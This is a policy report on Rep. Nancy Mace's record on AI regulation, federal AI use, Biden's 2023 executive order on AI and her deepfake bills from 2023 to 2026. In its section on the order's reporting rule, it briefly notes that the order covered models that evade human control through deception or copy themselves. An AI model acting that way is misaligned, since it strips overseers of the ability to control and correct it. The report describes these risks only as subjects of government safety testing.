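# Nancy Mace on AI regulation, innovation and competition with China, 2023 to 2026

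## 2023: the first AI hearings and Mace's starting position

Nancy Mace is a Republican member of the U.S. House of Representatives for South Carolina's first district. Her influence on AI policy comes mostly from chairing the House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation ("the subcommittee"), a post she took in early 2023. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that James Comer, who heads the parent committee, created the subcommittee by splitting an older panel on government operations. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) give the subcommittee "legislative and oversight jurisdiction" over information security, privacy and federal information technology. It can therefore work on bills, but only on those subjects. The parent committee deals mainly with the government's own staffing, purchasing and management, while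 general law on what private companies may build with AI belongs mostly to other committees. As chair, Mace could call hearings, question experts and officials under oath, and press agencies about duties that Congress had already assigned them.

Mace named AI as a topic in her first statement as chair, on February 1, alongside quantum computing and blockchain. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was then about two months old. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing Exploring Risks and Rewards Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, published before the first hearing, she said she wanted guardrails for the "social, moral, and ethical dilemmas" of AI and wanted to prevent "government overreach and inaction" from stifling innovation. Overreach and inaction are opposite problems, and she did not say where overreach would begin.

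### March 8, 2023: the statement ChatGPT wrote

Mace opened the subcommittee's first hearing, on whether the country was ready for a tech revolution, with a statement that she then said was "generated entirely by ChatGPT" (House Oversight Committee transcript, *Advances in AI*, 2023). The statement praised generative models (systems that produce text, images, video or music) but warned of lost jobs, invaded privacy and deeper inequality. It called for guidelines on developing and using AI, and for a "clear legal framework" to hold companies accountable for what their systems do.

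The statement may not reflect Mace's own views, although she chose to read it as chair and took none of it back. The House Oversight Committee's press release from the same day, *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023), names ChatGPT as the writer in its headline but credits Mace with highlighting the need for guidelines and a legal framework. Courthouse News quoted lines from the statement as Mace's while noting their origin, and MeriTalk reported that the witnesses broadly agreed with "the chairwoman's analysis." The release and both news reports rest on the same short, machine-written text, so they add no evidence about what Mace herself believed.

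There are good reasons to discount the statement. Mace presented it as a demonstration, and after the reveal she praised the speed of the technology, not the proposals. She did not tell the room what prompt she or her staff had used. The prompt may have included the legal framework, or it may be the kind of idea a chatbot produces when asked for a balanced speech on AI.

Mace had already asked for guardrails in her own words before the hearing, so the evidence for that position doesn't depend on the statement written with ChatGPT's help. The statement also called for legal accountability for AI companies, but she raised this in none of her questions that day, and by July she was calling regulation of the industry premature. The statement is therefore weak evidence that she ever wanted a liability law.

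### What she asked, and what the witnesses answered

Mace put her first question to Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive who chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit working on AI and other emerging technologies. She asked how the country could make AI "safe, transparent, and beneficial for society without stifling innovation." A question doesn't assert a position, but the wording gives some indication of hers. The first half is close to the ChatGPT statement's request for AI that was "ethical, transparent, and beneficial." The condition about innovation is not in that statement, but Mace had raised it before the hearing.

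Schmidt replied that people wrongly imagine the industry is building the machines of the *Terminator* films. "Not yet," Mace said. Schmidt advised relying on competition, federal money for basic research and skilled immigrants, and leaving lawmakers to "work on the edges where you have misuse." He based this advice on the argument about China in his opening remarks. China had announced that it meant to dominate AI by 2030, he said, and because AI will shape how people learn, work and entertain themselves, the country that leads will spread its own values through it. He also cited military and biological dangers, and concluded that the United States had to win. He told the senior Democrat on the panel, Gerry Connolly, that he regarded the matter as a national emergency.

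This is an argument for speed, and it does not by itself show that rules would cause the United States to lose its lead. Schmidt also supported some rules. He proposed that online platforms should know where their content comes from, know who their users are, publish how their algorithms work, and be held to what they publish.

Mace next asked Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, whether people could build AI that might endanger "humanity's existence," or whether that was "just science fiction." She described some of this talk as fear that came from a lack of knowledge. She was willing to raise extinction at a congressional hearing in early 2023, but the exchange does not show that she thought it likely.

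Mądry feared that companies would tune generative models for profit and the widest possible use, as they had tuned social media feeds. He considered this corrosive danger "more mundane" than a *Terminator* scenario, which did not much worry him. Mace agreed, said that algorithms already fed each political side more of its own extreme, and suggested that advances in AI would put this "on steroids." This was her clearest account of a harm that afternoon, and the harm came from the commercial choices of technology companies. Mądry accepted the comparison, added that children might trust ChatGPT instead of learning to reason, and said that government had to "step up" this time.

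Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, answered no to the question in the hearing's title. She said the country lacked guardrails, laws, public education and expertise inside government, and she urged Congress to legislate. She cited biased hiring tools, lower credit offers for women and wrongful arrests after faulty face matches, all familiar problems with existing systems. Mądry was more cautious about timing. He called AI a "very fast moving target" that rushed rules might miss, but he wanted the government to start questioning companies about their aims at once. Mace used her five minutes to question Schmidt and Mądry. The transcript's index lists written follow-up questions from her to every witness except Hickok.

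In closing, Mace said she did not think people were ready for what was coming "in a very short period of time." She predicted that within five years, if it was not happening already, "AI will be programming AI, and then what's next?" No witness had said this. People who raise this possibility usually worry that systems able to build their successors could improve faster than people can follow, and Mace returned to the subject in later hearings with questions about the "singularity." In March 2023 she did not elaborate, and the only step she proposed in response was a series of further hearings.

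### Spring and summer interviews

In April, Mace told Fox News that her biggest concern was criminals using AI to get past logins and steal consumer data, which she called "an imminent threat." In *AI can 'kill us,' but some in Congress don't even know how*, Raasch (2023) also reported that Mace rated her own understanding of AI at eight out of ten, while Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, rated his at five. Mace complained that some colleagues could not log in to Zoom or Facebook, and argued that members had to understand "what the technology is and what it isn't" before debating it.

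She was more enthusiastic about government use of AI. When the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI task force, she wrote to applaud its goal and to object that its founding memorandum didn't mention border security. In the same letter, published in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Questions DHS About New AI Task Force* (2023), she criticized the administration's AI policy as fragmented and asked for a "unified approach" that would complement the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. In an interview about the border, she told Fox News that AI could make it much faster to check the biometrics of people crossing illegally against terrorism watchlists. She also thought it could find waste and fraud in federal spending, though she added that "it can be abused" and that consumers needed protection.

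Mace made her most direct remarks on regulation in July. Asked about efforts to regulate the AI sector, she said "I think it's premature to do that," according to Fox News' *Nancy Mace warns Congress will be "last place" ready*. Her reasons were that government often overregulates, which stifles innovation and raises costs; that the United States is competing with China and other countries; and that a technology changing this quickly is hard to regulate. She said the government should be "guided by industry."

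This is awkward given the March hearing, where Mace had agreed with Mądry that social media algorithms, which companies had built largely without federal rules, were doing political damage. Mądry had drawn the opposite lesson from that history, warning that the government "cannot abdicate AI to the big tech." Mace's point about speed is stronger, since Mądry had made a similar one. But she used the word "premature" without saying what would make the time right.

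### The training bills of 2023 and 2025

A bill of Mace's own prompted the July interview. She and Connolly introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) on July 10. A law from the previous year had required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to run AI training for federal employees who buy goods and services. The new bill would have opened that program to supervisors, management officials, and staff in data and technology jobs. They would learn what AI is, how it works, what part data plays in it, its benefits and risks, how to reduce the risks to government, and what an agency should consider before using it. OMB could include the course in existing training.

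Comer offered a substitute text in committee. The House Oversight Committee's *Comparative Print* (2023) of the two versions shows that Mace's draft replaced the existing law's list of topics, while Comer's text amended that list line by line. One effect was that Comer's text kept an explicit reference to privacy that Mace's draft had dropped.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) put the bill's cost at $5 million through 2028, with five full-time employees to run the larger program, and found that it imposed no mandate on the private sector. Mace called it "a small bill" and argued that small parts make a big difference. The committee approved it 39 to 2 on July 12. Legilist's *AI Training Expansion Act of 2023*, a legislative tracking page, shows no further action before that Congress ended.

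Mace reintroduced the bill in June 2025 with Shontel Brown of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Connolly had died the month before, as FedScoop's *Nancy Mace reintroduces federal AI training bill* noted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025) covers the same groups of employees, but the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying and property, would instead run the program in coordination with OMB. The training would also have to follow OMB's guidance under two existing laws on federal AI use, so that staff learned the rules that applied to their agencies. PolicySoup's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*, another tracking page, still lists the bill as in committee.

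### September 14, 2023: agencies and their overdue homework

Mace was already concerned in 2023 with one of those two laws, the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. It required OMB to tell agencies how to acquire and use AI, and required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to work out how many people with AI skills the government needed. At the subcommittee's September hearing, Mace said that OMB was "more than 2 years behind schedule" and the personnel office more than a year late (House Oversight Committee, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). MeriTalk gives the deadlines as nine months for OMB and 18 months for the personnel office. By those dates, she was right about the personnel office, but OMB was a few days short of two years late. Hickok had also asked in March for OMB's delayed rules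 on agencies' use of AI.

In her opening statement, Mace argued for using more AI in government. She cited a Deloitte estimate that automating federal tasks could eventually save up to $41 billion a year, and another study that included 20,000 tax examiners and agents among the federal employees whose work AI would affect. On that basis, she questioned whether the Internal Revenue Service needed tens of thousands of new staff. Her figures don't fully support that doubt, because AI can affect a job without eliminating it.

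She also asked for safeguards against bias and intrusions on privacy, and said that designers sometimes struggle to explain what their own algorithms produce. Citing a Stanford white paper, she criticized agencies for omitting important systems, including a facial recognition program at Homeland Security, from the public lists of AI uses required by a Trump administration executive order. She said most of the policy debate was about policing private companies, but the executive branch should not lose sight of "getting its own house in order."

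Eric Hysen, Homeland Security's chief information officer, gave the kind of border example Mace had wanted in May. A machine learning model had flagged a car's crossing history at San Diego, and officers then found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl in the car. But her fellow Republican Clay Higgins, a former law enforcement officer, told the hearing he was "strongly against" the government using AI to enforce laws and regulations.

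Mace used much of her question time to ask Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, how often she had briefed the President on AI and how well he understood it. Prabhakar's only promise on the late guidance was "We will get there." Mace did not follow up on Prabhakar's testimony that the White House was preparing an executive order and that some AI risks would need new legislation. Mace promised further bills to make agencies use AI "effectively, safely, and transparently." Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, mentioned a bill he already had with her, the SEARCH Act, which would have agencies use AI to improve search on their websites.

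Six weeks later, on October 30, Biden signed the order. Until then, Mace had argued that neither Congress nor the country was ready for AI, and that federal agencies should use more of it under written rules. She had asked for guardrails on private companies in March and called regulating them premature in July, without naming a rule she would support.

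## 2023 to 2024: the case against Biden's executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 executive order") gave federal agencies roughly 150 tasks, ranging from visas for AI researchers to labeling AI-made images. Mace objected mainly to section 4.2, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from the companies building the largest AI models. Several of her claims depend on its exact wording.

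### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential "dual-use foundation models." These are large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception.

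The companies had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis," about:

- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make it safer

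Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing "real or virtual events," or models that copy themselves. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce could decide which models were large enough to count. Until it did, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 (100 septillion) computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The 10^26 threshold was also very high for the time. When Commerce proposed a permanent version of the rule in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds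 for models or clusters. The law firm Covington likewise thought that most AI systems might fall outside the rule, but warned in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that Commerce could use its discretion to widen it.

To make the reports in section 4.2 compulsory, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct private production for national defense. The section did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

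### December 6, 2023: "a critical distinction"

Five weeks after Biden signed the order, Mace was wary of it but not hostile. In her opening statement, published in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), she called AI "a triumph of American innovation" and then listed dangers her subcommittee had studied, including cyberattacks, deepfakes and "unchecked algorithmic bias." She noted that Biden had invoked "extraordinary emergency powers" to make companies report, but she did not call this unlawful. She said the order mostly had agencies deal with specific high-risk uses of AI "as opposed to regulating the technology itself," which she called "a critical distinction."

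The distinction fits most of the order but not section 4.2, which based the duty to report on how much computing went into a model, regardless of how it was later used. Her phrase "for the most part" allowed for that exception, and by March her case against the order centered on it.

She cared about the distinction because of China. She argued that suppressing "core AI innovation" at home would not stop China, and that falling behind in the race would make "all other risks seem tame by comparison." She gave no argument for ranking that risk above the others she had just listed. She reserved judgment on the order itself, saying that "no one can yet judge the impact," but doubted that agencies would meet its deadlines. She asked about slow government adoption of AI, missed timetables and conflicting agency rules, but not about the Defense Production Act.

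The Democrats had invited only one of the five witnesses. Connolly asked all five whether the order was a good start and noted for the record that they agreed. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, generally wanted software makers to be free to build without permission, but he called the order's narrow treatment of dual-use models "a reasonable exception to the rule." Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, firmly opposed licensing AI models but supported the order. Neither Hammond nor Ho read section 4.2 as a licensing scheme.

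In closing, Mace said that Congress should work out how existing laws "already apply" to AI before considering new ones. She said, "You cannot create bioweapons as it is today. Why would AI be any different?" She also called on industry to take the lead in working out what ethical AI looks like.

### March 21, 2024: "quite frankly, illegal"

Mace was much harsher at the subcommittee's next hearing on the order. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she said that Biden had gathered dozens of agencies into "a massive posse" to "ride herd" on the technology, and that his use of the Defense Production Act "appears to be executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal." Her prepared text, which the committee published as *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), doesn't include that last phrase and attributes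 the legal judgment to a group of state attorneys general rather than to Mace herself.

The order's wording hadn't changed since December, but on January 26 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In February, 20 state attorneys general, including Alan Wilson of South Carolina, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to challenge the order. They urged her "not to attempt to centralize control over AI," as Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like* (2024) reported. Mace thanked Wilson, and much of her legal argument follows the letter.

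Mace began with the point she had closed on in December, that a "plethora" of laws already applied to AI, from anti-discrimination to consumer protection statutes. She said unnecessary new laws could delay "lifesaving breakthroughs," so Congress was right to take a "first do no harm approach" and close loopholes in existing law. As an example of a loophole, she cited nonconsensual pornography altered with AI, on which she had introduced a bill.

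This is more useful than her July 2023 remark that regulation was "premature," because it gives a test for when a new rule is justified. Someone still has to find the gaps, though. In her bioweapons example, the law already forbids making the weapons, but the government can't learn from that ban whether a new model would help an amateur make one. Section 4.2 was meant to produce that kind of information. Ho had made a related point in December, when he argued that companies should report harms after they occurred, as makers of medical devices do, so that the government could write narrow rules instead of guessing. Mace's approach needs a source of such information, and in March she did not propose one.

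She also said that Congress had "wisely" not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Connolly disagreed. He said the current Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills that a witness had counted. "This is not a serious Congress," he said, arguing that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, another has to. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied that a slow Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us." Timmons was right about the law. Connolly had explained why a President would want to act, but the authority still had to come from a law that Congress had already passed.

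The dispute comes down to what the Defense Production Act allows. Mace described it as a way to secure critical goods "in time of war or national emergency" and asked what AI reports had to do with defense production. According to the Utah Attorney General, one of the letter's signers, the Act lets a President order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, argued to the subcommittee that there was no shortage to fix because the United States already led the world in AI. He added that reports would not increase supply and that the Act could not be used to bypass Congress.

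Commerce answered this from the text of the statute six months after the hearing, when it proposed its permanent rule; no one at the hearing had done so. A separate provision of the Act lets the President require reports and records from "any person" where necessary to administer it, including for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. Commerce reasoned that weapons and cybersecurity companies would soon build these models into their products, so the government had to know which models were reliable and secure. The Act also defines "national defense" broadly enough to include homeland security and energy production, which weakens Mace's objection that "we are not at war today." Biden had already used the law to deal with a shortage of baby formula, as The Washington Times (2024) noted in its report on the hearing.

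Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether any President had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Chilson and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, knew of no earlier case. But Commerce regularly uses the same provision to survey important industries about their finances, supply chains and research.

The standing duty to report safety tests was new. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the Act's wording and history both limit it to tangible problems of supply and production. Commerce's reasoning is fairly natural for models that the military might buy, but more strained for tests of whether a model could help terrorists. Mace had an arguable case but presented it as clear-cut, which she could do partly because she left out the power to collect information.

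Mace said that if AI is an emergency, it is not a temporary one, so the new powers would have no "logical sunset." Section 4.2 had no end date. Chilson added that the order offered "no limiting principle" to stop a President from demanding secrets in some other field. These are good objections to using emergency powers for a permanent condition, but any later President could cancel an executive order in a day, and a statute is harder to undo.

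### "Even considering" and "daily"

Mace made two factual claims about the reporting rule that the order does not support.

Mace said that developers had to notify the government "if they are even considering developing new AI systems." The order applied to companies "demonstrating an intent" to develop a dual-use model, and a company that is still considering a project has not yet formed an intent. Commerce's proposed rule covered activities that a company planned within six months. Mace also left out the word "powerful," which came before "new AI systems" in her prepared text, and this made the rule sound as if it covered any AI product. In her questions later that morning, she correctly limited it to dual-use foundation models but repeated "even considering."

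She also told the witnesses that companies had to share "the crown jewel secrets of the most powerful AI systems on earth" with Commerce "on a daily basis." Section 4.2 of the order said "on an ongoing basis" and did not mention daily reports. Commerce later proposed quarterly ones. Companies had to say who held a model's weights and how they protected them, but they did not have to hand the weights over. No witness corrected her, including the one who defended the order. In her opening statement, she had accurately said that companies must "regularly" provide sensitive data such as test results.

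### Would reporting help China?

Mace worried most that the United States would "relinquish our current lead in AI to China," with "catastrophic implications for our military preparedness." She thought section 4.2 made this more likely in two ways.

The first was that reporting "could scare away would-be innovators," or lead them to take their technology abroad. Chilson told Timmons that companies might keep their models below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, and that other countries were already recruiting American AI firms with promises of lighter rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought even the order's vague provisions would signal to innovators that Washington expected them to ask permission.

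None of them named a company that had left or scaled back, and the rule had little to do with the would-be innovators Mace had in mind. Commerce described the companies over the threshold as "well-resourced" and estimated that the permanent version of the rule would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, which companies that can pay for training runs of that size can afford. Mace gave the example of an American firm that photographs the whole earth every day with more than 200 satellites and had used AI to cut searches of its images from hours or days to minutes. She said she never wanted regulation to slow the firm down, but she did not say that it trained models using anywhere near 10^26 operations. Chilson's better argument was that the rest of the order defined AI so broadly that agencies might end up regulating ordinary software.

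Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, disagreed. She expected the order to help companies innovate by giving them "improved certainty" about what the government wanted. She too made a prediction without citing a measured case to support it.

Mace's second argument, about espionage, was stronger. A government that collects the industry's secrets in one place has to protect them, and hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before. Mace cited John Villasenor, who had argued in Brookings' *How the White House's AI executive order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* that an adversary would try to steal the government's database of computing clusters because it "provides a target list for a future cyberattack." Mace extended his warning, which concerned the clusters' location and computing power, to everything companies reported.

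Commerce's later proposal supports Mace here. Eight months after sending out its first survey, the department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. It promised to keep the answers confidential under the Act, but a legal ban on disclosure does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. It also proposed that companies email their quarterly notices of planned training runs.

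### Four questions, four witnesses

Mace told the panel that she was "a big fan of 'yes' or 'no,'" and put a series of questions to all four witnesses.

| Mace's question | Thierer | Huddleston | Chilson | Turner Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we trust Commerce to keep this data from China or another adversary? | No | No direct answer; cybersecurity needs more discussion | No, "and we should not have to" | Yes |
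| Should government be the ultimate arbiter of disinformation and social harm in AI systems? | No | No | "Absolutely not" | Yes, alongside civil society and industry |
| Should developers have to hand over all test results and data, even on politics or religion? | No | No direct answer; "highly concerning" | No | Yes, "especially in high stakes" |
| Could the same use of the Act justify demands on firms in any emerging technology? | Yes | Yes | Expected so | No direct answer; Congress should legislate |

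The R Street Institute's own account, *Testimony in Review* (2024), says the majority's witnesses agreed that Commerce could not be trusted with the data. Huddleston was clearly a critic of the order but did not go that far.

The three-to-one split is weak evidence of expert opinion, since Republicans had chosen three of the witnesses. Two of the questions also went well beyond section 4.2, which gave no one the power to rule on disinformation and called for the results of red-team tests, not all test data. Mace feared that officials would misuse whatever they collected, and she cited the claims by former intelligence officials that Hunter Biden's laptop was Russian disinformation. Fox News' *Educational use of artificial intelligence is expanding* quoted a similar warning from the attorneys general, that the government could "exert pressure to bend those AI models to the administration's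 liking." The order's reference to tools that "influence real or virtual events" is vague enough to give this fear some basis, though it is far from a rule about politics or religion.

Turner Lee replied that her colleagues were "conflating" government surveillance with accountability for high-stakes systems. When Mace turned to the Defense Production Act, Turner Lee said Biden had invoked it "in absence of congressional action" and that "Congress just needs to act and legislate." She did not defend its use on the merits. She conceded a good deal to Mace by treating the Act as a substitute for a law Congress had not written, but she also put the responsibility back on Mace and her colleagues. Thierer also wanted Congress to write a national AI policy, but a much more permissive one. Mace proposed no replacement for the reporting rule that day.

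Mace supported parts of the order. She was "glad" that it contained "numerous provisions" to strengthen the government's AI workforce and make it easier for agencies to buy AI from private companies. In December, she had also supported its measures to recruit and keep AI experts. This support matches her work on training bills and overdue agency guidance. She wanted the executive branch to be "proactive" in using AI for defense, homeland security and benefit programs, but objected when it made demands on the companies that build AI.

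### The TikTok vote

Mace's distrust of government and her concern about China both gave her reasons to oppose the order's reporting rule. The two concerns had conflicted eight days before the March hearing, when the House voted on a bill to make ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The bill passed 352 to 65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series I* (2024), and Fox News' *Rep. Cammack defends TikTok legislation* lists Mace among the 15 Republicans who voted no. A statement from her office, *Rep. Nancy Mace Opposes Government Overreach In TikTok Ban* (2024), compared the proposal to censorship in communist countries and quoted her as saying, "Let's not give the government any more power to control social media." That Friday she told the talk show host Bill Maher that it was a First Amendment issue and "potentially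 a Fifth Amendment issue," as reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *'Don't Kid Yourself': Nancy Mace, Bill Maher Spar Over Potential TikTok Ban*. Maher answered that China could keep the app innocent until it needed to change people's minds. Her statement acknowledged "legitimate security concerns" but named no other remedy. On this bill, she put limiting her own government ahead of limiting a Chinese company, though a bill about speech is an imperfect guide to her views on chips or weapons.

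### January 2025

President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. That ended the reporting rule but left the argument over the Defense Production Act unsettled. In June 2026 Trump signed an AI security order that asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the tasks in Trump's order are similar to those in Biden's, and notes that Trump's order stops short of formal licensing.

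## 2023 to 2026: support for laws against sexual deepfakes

Mace opposed general rules for AI but wanted new criminal laws against sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images that seem to show a real person naked or having sex. She saw this as closing a loophole, in line with her "first do no harm" approach. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript of March 21, 2024, she said her own bill would ensure that distributing nonconsensual pornography "is not immune from criminal prosecution just because it has been altered" with AI.

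A law of this kind punishes the person who posts a fake nude, whatever software they used, and puts no new duties on the company that trained the model. The executive order's reporting rule put duties on developers before anyone had misused a model. Mace could therefore support a deepfake law and oppose the reporting rule without contradicting herself.

### November 8, 2023: "a huge gap in law"

The subcommittee held its first deepfake hearing nine days after Biden signed the order. Announcing it, Mace said Congress had to get a handle on "both the underlying technology and how it's used" (House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing on Deepfakes* (2023)). At the hearing, she talked mostly about how deepfakes were used. Her examples included fraud, a fake clip of Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender, and pornographic images of girls at a New Jersey high school that male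 classmates had passed around (hearing transcript, House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024)).

Mace said she was "not interested in banning all synthetic images or videos that offend some people." She pointed to voluntary standards as a way to help viewers tell real from fake. The standards let creators embed a record of a file's origin and any AI editing. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, also favored such records but said they mattered less for sexual deepfakes, where real versus fake is "often beside the point." For example, classmates can humiliate a girl with a nude that everyone knows is fake.

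Mace then asked about the law. A federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 6851, lets people sue over the disclosure of intimate images, but she said it "relates to real images and videos, not to deepfakes." Timmons said the statute allowed damages of $150,000 and asked whether deepfake victims could already sue under it. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, said there was an argument that they could, but he doubted it would succeed.

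The witnesses doubted that technology alone would solve the problem. David Doermann, a computer scientist who had managed research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said detection tools were perhaps 85 percent reliable, and that each new one prompted forgers to hide the traces it looked for. Gregory wanted federal law to cover synthetic images, and he wanted search engines to make them harder to find. Overton recommended criminal and civil penalties for both creators and distributors, without a heavy burden of proving intent. Mace's bill four months later followed much of Overton's advice on criminal law.

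### March 12, 2024: a mother from Westfield

Dorota Mani, whose daughter was one of the New Jersey victims, testified at the second hearing. In the House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), she said that Westfield High School announced the girls' names over the intercom and suspended one boy for one day. The school's conduct rules still mentioned pagers and Walkmans. She asked for AI laws, school policies and education.

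Mace had personal reasons to care about the subject. She told Mani that a classmate had raped her when she was 16, and that she had recently learned of more than a dozen women in her district who appeared to have been recorded without their consent. This had led her to read the voyeurism laws, and she called South Carolina's penalty for a first offense, a $500 fine and up to three years in jail, "offensive."

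Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued against new AI laws, as Mace usually does. He said AI was already "heavily regulated" because fraud and harassment are illegal with any tool. But he too saw gaps in the law on AI-made sexual images and supported filling them. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argued that the right to sue was not enough, since suits are expensive and many offenders cannot pay damages. Mace agreed, and wanted victims to be able to get an image back and know that all copies were gone from "every device, any cloud, anywhere online."

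The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 36 million reports of child sexual exploitation in 2023, including 4,700 reports of AI-made material. More than 70 percent of the AI reports came from platforms other than the companies whose tools had made the images. The center's John Shehan asked Congress to consider liability for AI platforms that facilitate such images, and urged developers not to train models on open collections of pictures that often contain abuse. Mace did not take up either idea, and at the two hearings she proposed no rules for political deepfakes or for AI developers.

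### Mace's bill, H.R. 7567

Mace had introduced her main deepfake bill on March 6, six days before Mani testified. In the Office of Rep. Nancy Mace's *Mace Introduces Bill Aimed to Combat the Growing Threat of Deepfake Pornography* (2024), she said it "addresses a gap in our legal framework." The text of H.R. 7567, U.S. Congress' *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* (2024), would have worked as follows:

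- **Offense:** It would have been a federal crime to "knowingly or recklessly" produce or distribute a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to cause someone else to do so. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine, or both. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the offender meant harm, and making the image was enough even if nobody else saw it.
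- **Images covered:** A digital forgery had to show nudity or sexual activity, and a reasonable person had to be able to take it for real. An obvious cartoon would not have counted. Public figures had the same protection as anyone else.
- **Exceptions:** People could share an image in good faith with the police, in court, for medical purposes, or to report or investigate it.
- **Platforms:** A service was not liable for what its users posted unless it distributed the image knowingly or recklessly. It had no duty to look for images or take them down.

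The bill might have applied to some makers of AI tools, although it did not mention them. Someone who runs a "nudify" app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, arguably causes the production of forgeries. The exemption for platforms might not have protected the app's operator, because it covered only content that someone else provides, and the app generates the picture itself. The developer of a general image model would have been much harder to convict, since a prosecutor would have had to prove at least recklessness.

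Mace's account of the loophole was also slightly inaccurate. She spoke as if sharing a real image was already a crime and altering it with AI let people avoid prosecution. But nine days earlier, she had told the deepfake hearing that the federal remedy for real images was "just a civil right of action, not even criminal." On its own, H.R. 7567 would have made sharing a convincing fake nude of an adult a specific federal crime, while victims of real images would still have had to rely mainly on lawsuits.

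The bill did not advance beyond the House Judiciary Committee, according to Congress Docket's legislative tracking page, *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024*. Mace reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2564. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2025* is referral to the same committee.

She also supported civil remedies. LegiScan's *US HB7569* lists her among the sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act of 2024, a bill by New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to strengthen victims' rights to relief over sexual deepfakes. It died when that Congress ended. Mace's other bills from this period dealt with voyeurism, revenge porn and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). One would have raised the maximum civil penalty for nonconsensual pornography from $150,000 to $500,000, according to her office's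 *Rep. Nancy Mace Reintroduces Bill to Crack Down on Nonconsensual Pornography* (2025).

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress instead passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The law, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime under certain conditions to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including "digital forgeries" (Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025)). The maximum prison term for publication is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. The criminal provisions seem to target users who post images, not platforms, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025).

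Sites and apps that mainly carry users' content must also give people a way to request removal of an image, and must take it down within 48 hours of a valid request. They must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules, while the Justice Department prosecutes the crimes.

LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports that the House passed the bill 409 to 2. Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison cast the two no votes, so Mace either voted for it or missed the vote. In July 2025 she introduced the RESPECT Act, which would impose tougher penalties for sharing, or threatening to share, real or AI-made explicit images. Her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Files Bill To Crack Down On Revenge Porn* (2025) describes her bill as "building on" the new law.

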